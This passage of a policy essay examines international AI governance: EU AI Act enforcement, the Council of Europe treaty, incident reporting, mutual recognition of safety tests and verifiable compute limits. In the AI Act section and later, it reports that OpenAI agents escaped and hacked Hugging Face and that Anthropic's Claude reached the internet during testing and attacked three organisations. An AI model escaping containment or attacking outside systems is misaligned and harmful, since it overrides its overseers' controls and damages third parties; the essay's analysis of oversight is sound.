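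Under such a deal, the United States would take most of the risk, because China could keep the chips once it had them but stop the tests at any moment. The United States could reduce that risk by releasing the chips in instalments, each after a round of tests. China would then risk a new president or an angry Congress halting the deliveries after Chinese companies had shown their models to outsiders. Bessent has not hinted at such an offer, and says the president has taken "a very firm line" on American chip limits.

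## The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty

The European Union has few AI developers near the frontier, but American and Chinese companies want to sell to its 450 million people. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them if they offer powerful models there without following the EU's AI Act. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, has opened a binding treaty on AI for signature, which the United States has signed but not ratified.

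### Selling to Europe and copying Europe

Companies often follow EU rules outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, as Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* recounts. A company that wants European customers must meet European rules, and if separate versions are expensive, it may sell the European one everywhere, without any other government having to agree. Car manufacturers similarly met California's strict standards because they wanted its customers, and national standards followed. Liefferink and colleagues count this as structural leadership through market power.

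Governments can also copy the law itself, which would be leadership by example. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, EU policymakers meant the Act as a blueprint for other countries. Market access can encourage copying, because a company that already meets the EU's rules has a reason to want its rivals at home to bear the same costs.

A European rule spreads further through the market when companies can't easily treat Europe separately. Suppose a developer that earns €2 billion a year in Europe has to spend €30 million testing a new model for dangerous abilities. The results hold for every copy, so customers in Brazil get a tested model too. If a rule requires labels on AI-generated pictures, the developer can switch them on for European users alone. If a rule would delay a launch by three months, the developer can launch elsewhere first and lose at most €500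 million in European sales. Meta kept some of its Llama models out of the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. Rules on testing and security are therefore the most likely to affect models worldwide, and the Act's rules for frontier developers are mostly about testing and security.

### What the Act requires of frontier developers

Most of the AI Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of these models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the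 Act presumes a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year for the power to enforce them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, which the Commission can use in turn:

- It can demand documents and information from the developer.
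- If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with outside experts and access to the source code.
- It can order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that the Commission can fine a company wherever it is based, and can do so merely for refusing to provide information.

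*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) describes technical dialogues with companies as the Commission's "first tool of choice". The Commission may have little alternative, because the unit that oversees the most advanced models is small. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

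Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The list includes no major Chinese developer. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, but signatories expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

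Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter, which is probably the best example so far of his ideas becoming part of rules backed by penalties. The chapter requires a safety framework much like those that companies had already promised in Seoul, so the EU did not originate the frameworks, but it has made them harder to abandon.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

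The Act's first big test concerns what happens inside laboratories. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

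*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches this far. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although neither company meant to run such a test. OpenAI's duties already applied when the Hugging Face breach happened, though the company could point out that the Commission's powers had not yet taken effect.

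If the companies win this argument, the Act will place few requirements on a dangerous model until they decide to sell it. If the Commission wins, it will be able to question how an American company runs experiments in California. Either way, the EU would be using its market to control companies rather than win over other governments, which falls short of structural leadership in Young's sense. Unlike the ozone treaty's trade bans, the AI Act makes no exception for a country that regulates frontier models as strictly as the EU does.

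### Who has copied the Act?

Few governments have followed the European model. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru was an exception, with two AI laws similar to the EU's, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill died when its parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The table also includes some later laws and some governments that took a different approach.

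| Place | Law or policy | Relation to the EU's Act |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | two AI laws | follow the European pattern |
| Brazil | bill passed by the Senate, December 2024 | sorts AI systems by risk, like the Act |
| South Korea | law in force since January 2026 | stricter duties for "high-impact" uses, but much smaller fines |
| Vietnam | law in force since March 2026 | sorts AI systems by risk |
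| Japan | law passed in May 2025 | promotes AI and sets no fines |
| India | guidelines, November 2025 | rely mainly on existing laws |
| California | law signed in September 2025 | similar duties for frontier developers, but a separate origin |

Laws modelled on the Act resemble it mostly in how they treat risky uses of AI, such as in hiring or medicine. The EU has postponed its own rules on these uses through an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026. Most of the rules now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices apply from August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law also softened a duty to train staff and banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. South Korea's rules took effect nearly two years before the European ones they resemble. A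 minister elsewhere who wants to copy the Act now has to explain why the EU delayed its own rules. The amendments did not change frontier developers' duties, and they gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers.

There are also good reasons not to copy the Act. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) collects objections from critics who think that European rules fit poorly in countries with different social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. For example, analysts cited by CEPA doubt that Peru has the oversight to make its laws work. The EU may have more influence through its methods than through whole laws. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the Act is mostly procedural and open-ended, and so suits an exchange in which regulators learn from one another.

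California matters most for frontier AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. By Liefferink and colleagues' test, it is at most a partial follower of the EU. Its law came less than three months after the EU's code and requires similar safety frameworks, but the law's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, had been trying to regulate frontier models since early 2024, and the governor had vetoed his first bill. The state was also building on the Seoul promises. China is not a follower, since it regulated public chatbots in 2023, a year before the EU adopted the Act.

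### Have companies changed their products?

The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies and found that 47 per cent of those that cite the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. It called the Act's effect "visible, significant" but "not yet broad-based", according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026).

The 47 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because it is a share only of the companies that mention the Act. Suppose 100 of the 2,973 companies mention it, 53 from the EU and 47 from elsewhere. If 600 of the 2,973 are EU companies, about 9 per cent of EU companies mention the Act, compared with about 2 per cent of the others. A company can also mention a law without changing any product in response. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies responded to earlier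 EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services or making special versions for Europe.

Privacy law offers better evidence, because researchers can measure what websites do. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) looked at 525 popular sites from several countries and found that they made 50.5 per cent fewer connections to trackers when visited from Germany and Spain than when visited from outside the EU. Only 28 per cent of the sites showed cookie banners in every country, and many others showed them mainly in the EU. The study calls the law a "Brussels shield" for those sites, because it protects Europeans and does little for anyone else. Privacy is supposed to be the great success of the Brussels effect, yet many sites still limit protections to Europeans, so AI companies could well do the same with any rule they can apply to European users alone.

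A frontier model's safety tests are harder to confine to Europe, but their worldwide use doesn't prove that Europe caused it. The leading companies tested their models before the Act required it, and California also regulates them. The evidence would be stronger if a company changed or delayed a model everywhere after the Commission objected to it. The Commission has not yet announced any such objection.

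### The Council of Europe's convention

While the EU was finishing its law, a larger group of governments was negotiating a treaty. The talks included the Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 other countries, among them the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. China did not take part. Governments adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

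The Council of Europe (2024) treaty requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights could be significantly affected by an AI system must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and to complain to an authority. Governments must assess the risks of AI systems, test them before first use where appropriate, and consider whether some uses need a ban. Each party must also set up independent oversight and report to the others within two years of joining. The treaty has no special rules for frontier models, no international inspectors and no fines.

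The Council of Europe treaty also has large exemptions. National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. The treaty requires such activities to respect international law, but it leaves each government to judge its own conduct. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The July escapes might fall under that exception if the intrusions exposed people's private data.

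The hardest question in the negotiations was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to bind only public bodies, while the European Commission wanted companies covered. Under the Swiss chairman, Thomas Schneider, the negotiators agreed that every party must address the risks from private companies, but may choose between applying the treaty's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces the treaty's coverage of public and private bodies to the context in which governments negotiated it. In their declarations, Norway said it will apply the principles to companies, the EU said it will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

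The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of October 2026, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, but only one ratification, by the EU. More than two years after the signing ceremony, the treaty is still not binding, because it needs five ratifications to come into force. At least three must come from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member, so all three are still missing.

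### A treaty without the main developers

When the convention opened for signature, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced that the European AI Act "goes global", as Eunews reported, though the treaty includes none of the Act's duties on frontier developers. The United States signed under Joe Biden, but under customary international law a signature only obliges a government not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it decides whether to ratify. Donald Trump's government rejects global governance of AI and is unlikely to ratify. Even a future president who ratified the treaty could choose "other appropriate measures" for OpenAI and Anthropic, and those might require very little of them.

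The Europeans therefore weakened the treaty to keep the Americans in the talks, and may end up with the weaker terms but without American participation. They were in a similar position on climate after the Paris Agreement. The compromise is easier to defend on AI, because a treaty with strict rules for companies would probably have lost Canada and Japan as well, and it still would not have applied to American laboratories.

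The convention could do some good where governments use AI themselves, for example to decide on welfare payments or to identify suspects. It would change little in the EU, which already has the AI Act, but would matter more in countries such as Moldova or Uruguay, where citizens would gain a right to complain and a later government could not quietly repeal it. The convention's preamble also allows parties to add further agreements on specific issues. Governments added the Montreal Protocol to a similarly weak ozone convention, but by then the United States was demanding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

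## Which leadership different AI agreements would need

Two years after his article on leadership, Young tested its ideas more widely. In *Polar politics*, Young and Osherenko (1993) worked with researchers from several Arctic countries to compare negotiations over the environment and resources of the far north. Governments reached agreement on North Pacific fur seals, the Svalbard archipelago, polar bears, the ozone layer and cross-border air pollution. They never agreed on Arctic haze, the pollution that drifts north from industrial regions and hangs in the polar air.

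### What six negotiations can show

The researchers checked every case against the same list of hypotheses. Young expected talks to succeed more often when the parties had a simple solution that all of them thought fair, a clear way to catch cheats, and an outside shock that pushed them to act. He also expected talks to succeed when effective leaders emerged and to fail when none did. In 1991 he had made the stronger claim that at least two of his three kinds of leader must be present.

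Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) report in *Interests, Power, Knowledge* that the evidence went against only two of the hypotheses, in one case each. It therefore went against the leadership hypothesis in at most one case. But five successes is a small sample. Even if only 55 per cent of all successful negotiations had strong leaders, a researcher who picked five at random would find leaders in all five about one time in twenty. Young and Osherenko also did not pick at random, but chose cases that mattered to the Arctic.

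The single failure, Arctic haze, is hard to interpret. Scientists rediscovered the haze in 1971, and by 2000 the chance of a treaty had gone. *Science and International Environmental Nonregimes* attributes this mainly to factors to do with the science, which might suggest that the talks lacked an intellectual leader. But they may simply have lacked the luck that helped another agreement. Governments signed a convention on air pollution across Europe in 1979, and Levy and colleagues trace its impetus to the Soviet Union's wish to look cooperative during wider talks on European security.

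Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007), in *International Nonregimes*, criticize the whole field for having no control groups. Researchers who study only regimes that formed can mistake a common feature for a necessary one. Expert networks, for example, are reputed to be vital to environmental treaties, but they were just as active on coral reefs, for which no treaty exists. Leaders could likewise be common without being necessary. AI already has eminent scientists and willing brokers but no binding global rules.

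Levy and colleagues advise against looking for necessary conditions, because regimes can form in several ways. For AI, it is more useful to ask what is blocking a particular agreement and who could remove the obstacle. Hasenclever and colleagues describe a ranking of four kinds of problem by the political scientist Michael Zürn that helps answer this. The table lists them from easiest to hardest and matches them with possible AI agreements.

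| What the states want | Closest AI agreement |
|---|---|
| The same outcome, but each doubts the other | reporting of serious incidents |
| Common rules, but each prefers its own | safety tests that other countries accept |
| To cheat while the others comply | verified limits on dangerous systems |
| One state is content without any agreement | any of these, while Washington rejects global rules |

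### Reporting what went wrong

The channel between the United States and China covers only those two governments and does not define an incident. A wider agreement would require developers to report serious incidents to a national authority, which would warn other countries at risk. The reports would also give the existing scientific panels better evidence.

Few countries have domestic rules on reporting serious AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on serious incidents. Of these, 27 record a duty or recommendation to report, and 78 record that neither exists. Britain has 44 provisions across the four areas of AI governance in the study, but only two concern incident reporting. Andy Burnham, who wants quick reporting in his Manchester Compact, could start by requiring it in Britain.

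Governments would first have to agree on which AI incidents must be reported. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious harm, such as a death or major damage to property. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a dispute over whether reports should also cover minor incidents and near misses. A rule limited to serious harm would not cover an agent that escapes from a test and does no damage, though other laboratories would want to know about it. Small harms can also add up. Suppose a faulty update makes a medical chatbot give slightly wrong doses to three patients in each of 20 countries. No country would have a serious incident to report, but one fault would have harmed 60 patients. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that EU rules for banks already add up incidents that share a root cause. But under a broad rule, officials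 may miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones.

Developers would have to give up some secrecy, and they fear lawsuits and fines if they do. Aviation rules could serve as a partial model. International rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, and the American system gives people who report safety problems limited immunity from enforcement, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Immunity takes away some of regulators' power to punish carelessness, so governments could limit immunity to prompt and complete reports.

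A structural leader could give countries a reason to join by sharing warnings only with those that send their own. The EU could also make reporting to the common system a condition of selling in Europe. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests reporting deadlines that range from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. It also recommends that governments support independent databases, which could be used to check what companies report. That would give rivals some protection against each other's failure to report incidents, although outsiders may never learn of an incident that stays inside a laboratory.

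The intellectual work is mostly defining an AI incident and writing a scale of severity. The OECD already has a definition and runs a monitor of AI incidents, but China is not a member, so a broker would have to bring the OECD's work into a forum that includes China. Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, who co-chair the next UN Dialogue, could propose a common reporting form in May 2027. Someone would then have to revise the form after the first real incidents, so the job needs a small permanent office and a director who serves for perhaps five years.

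### Tests that other countries accept

The network of testing institutes already has a guide to good practice. The next step would be mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. American and European aviation authorities already rely on much of each other's work when they certify aircraft. Such recognition lasts only as long as the authorities trust each other's work. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the Europeans insisted on their own review before letting the model fly again.

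Mutual recognition can reward countries for joining. Suppose ten countries each require a safety test that costs €4 million and takes a month. A developer from a member country can sell in all ten after passing one test, while a developer from outside the group has to pass all ten, at a cost of €40 million. Large developers could easily afford that, but they would care about the delay if they had to take the tests one after another, which would give their governments a commercial reason to join.

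This works only if somebody makes the tests compulsory first, which most members of the network do not do. The EU is best placed to act as structural leader because it can already restrict the sale of models whose developers fail to deal with serious risks. It would have to offer something in return, such as accepting an American institute's results in place of its own evaluation. The Commission would then give up the final decision on some models, and American companies could no longer choose their own tests.

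Each government would also prefer its own tests, and a country that wanted to attract developers might make them easy. To prevent this, a second institute could repeat a random sample of tests. The two institutes' results could still differ by chance, even if both were honest. If a model can solve about half of the tasks of a certain kind, and each institute tries it on 100 of them, their results can differ by 14 percentage points through chance alone. With 1,000 tasks each, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. The agreement should therefore state how many tasks a test must contain and how large a gap triggers an inquiry.

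American and Chinese testers could begin with a joint exercise like the one for ozone modellers in Würzburg. Both sides would run the same tests on an open-weight model, so neither would have to give the other access to a closed one. They would have to leave out the most sensitive tests at first, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may reveal how to build one.

A Singaporean might be a good broker, because Singapore belongs to the network and has hosted international talks on research priorities. China may see Britain, which coordinates the network, as too close to Washington. The broker would need at least three or four years to run several rounds of joint tests before asking governments to rely on the results.

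### Limits that rivals could check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would stop work towards systems far more capable than people until developers could continue safely, without restricting current uses of AI. States would limit the number of calculations in a training run, and inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them.

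A rough calculation shows why the chips matter. An advanced AI chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second and might average 40 per cent of that in a long training run. The table shows how long a hidden group of such chips would take to reach two possible limits, the lower of which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| Hidden chips | 10^25 calculations | 10^26 calculations |
|---|---|---|
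| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

Inspectors who could find every group of 10,000 chips within six months would thus catch a violation of the higher limit before training finished, but not of the lower one. Better training methods make violations harder to catch in time. If researchers halve the number of calculations needed for a given ability every year, then after three years 1,000 chips can do in 36 days what used to take them 290.

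For this reason the draft also bans some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that the ban might cover research that would help developers evade inspectors, such as ways to spread one training run over many sites. But a few researchers with a good idea are much harder to find than a data centre. In November 2025 the institute thought its plan would work if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that new methods could weaken it.

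Imperfect inspection can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose states X and Y each gain 4 if both respect the limits and lose 3 if both race. A state that cheats successfully gains 8, but if inspectors catch it in time, the race resumes and it loses 3. Cheating then gains a state more on average than complying only if the chance of getting caught is below 4 in 11, or about 36 per cent. If successful cheating gains 30, inspectors must catch nearly four in five attempts to deter it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that several incomplete methods can work together. Three independent methods that each catch half of all attempts to cheat would together catch seven in eight.

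This agreement would demand by far the most. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and China would give up the chance to overtake it. Developers and their investors would lose much of the profit they expect, and patients might wait longer for treatments that more capable AI could have found. Both governments would also have to let foreign inspectors near their most valuable technology. In the proposals for research restrictions, the inspectors work for a technical body staffed by some of the member states, and the choice of staff affects how much rivals trust the results and how much they fear spying.

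A structural leader would need to control chips and be willing to attach conditions to their sale. The United States could allow sales of advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection, a condition much like the ozone treaty's trade clauses. It would need help from the other countries in the chip supply chain, and Congress would have to pass a law letting inspectors into American laboratories. The institute itself says the political will does not exist yet.

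Both sides would want the right to withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) takes the START treaty of 1991, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest precedent. It had a term of 15 years, and a party could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. Six months is a short time to build missiles, but on the figures in the table, 100,000 idle chips could complete a 10^26 run in a month. An AI treaty might therefore have to keep the chips sealed until the notice period ended.

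American and Soviet negotiators worked on START for nine years. A summit host with one year in office could not broker AI talks of that length. Such talks would need permanent delegations and a broker whom both powers trusted and neither could easily replace. A senior official appointed by the next UN Secretary-General might qualify, since both powers can veto the choice of Secretary-General.

Scientists and engineers can start working on verification before governments are ready for an agreement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a project at an American national laboratory to develop ways to verify a treaty, with a contract for Nvidia to help build monitoring devices into chips. According to the study of verification mechanisms, some of this work cannot be hurried, and good verification can itself make governments more willing to agree. That seems right for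 a government that wants limits but does not trust its rival, but verification would not persuade a government that thinks the danger is imaginary. Experts still disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, so an intellectual leader would have to supply evidence about that likelihood as well as the monitoring devices.

### Where the ozone comparison fails

In *International Regime Formation*, a thesis on ozone and global warming, Rowlands lists scientific consensus, tolerable costs and fairness as preconditions for a regime. The ozone negotiators could meet all three with the help of a fund. Limits on frontier AI would currently fail at least the first two. DuPont gave up a product that earned it little compared with its other business, then sold the replacements. A company whose whole value depends on building the next model has no similar substitute to sell.

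The gains from an AI agreement also differ in kind from those of the ozone agreement. Hasenclever and colleagues separate goods that states value for their own sake from goods they value only by comparison with rivals, and expect agreements on the second kind to be among the hardest. Preventing a case of skin cancer in Japan did not leave the United States worse off, whereas a lead in AI is worth having largely because others lack it. Yet people want much of what AI offers, such as better medicine, for its own sake, and negotiators can leave it out of the limits. Each side would have to give up less if the limits covered a narrower list of dangerous abilities.

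AI looks more like climate change in these respects. *Leadership and Climate Talks* finds that individuals had plenty of influence early on, when governments were mostly absent, but had much less once states and organised opponents arrived. Because the problem was so hard, the leadership that did emerge often did not last. The scientists and company heads who put AI on the agenda in 2023 had a similar early opportunity, but they now face governments with firm positions.

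There are good reasons to doubt this pessimism. A few chip makers and developers dominate frontier AI, which is more concentrated than the CFC industry ever was. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use huge amounts of electricity. Negotiators could deal with a dozen companies and five or six governments. Levy and colleagues accept that a small group of leading states can set up a regime without a hegemon.

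But any member of a small group can wreck the deal by refusing, and China is working hard to replace foreign chips. Concentration helps mostly with training, because finished models are easy to copy, so a treaty would have to prevent a dangerous model from being trained. The pace of change is also a problem, but an AI treaty could borrow the ozone treaty's binding votes and let its members revise technical limits every few months.

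### A shock, or a coalition without Washington

Young expected shocks to help regimes form, and the ozone hole did. The escape of OpenAI's agents probably helped bring about the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, but it led to no limits. A larger accident might frighten the two governments into accepting limits, but each might also blame the other and race harder. The First World War stopped the Svalbard talks for six years, and the treaty of 1920 was radically different from the proposals of 1914, according to Levy and colleagues. Governments in a panic will probably use whatever draft is available, which is a good reason to prepare one in advance.

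Middle powers could go ahead with incident reporting and common tests without waiting for a shock. The EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada are large enough markets for developers to care about. The countries backing Norway and Finland's call for international control over AI might join them. If they all adopted the same reporting form and accepted one another's tests, American companies would have to deal with both, whatever the White House thought.

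Limits on frontier AI would need the United States and China, because a ban on dangerous AI that left them out would cover almost none of the companies able to build it. In 1997 Canada and other middle powers brought about a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty still did some good, because each member could destroy its own mines and spare its own people. But several members that border Russia have since withdrawn because they feared a neighbour that had kept its mines. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could try to force an agreement on AI by withholding chipmaking machines, memory and chips, but South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military support, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally. None of them is likely to take that risk unless an American government wants the same agreement.
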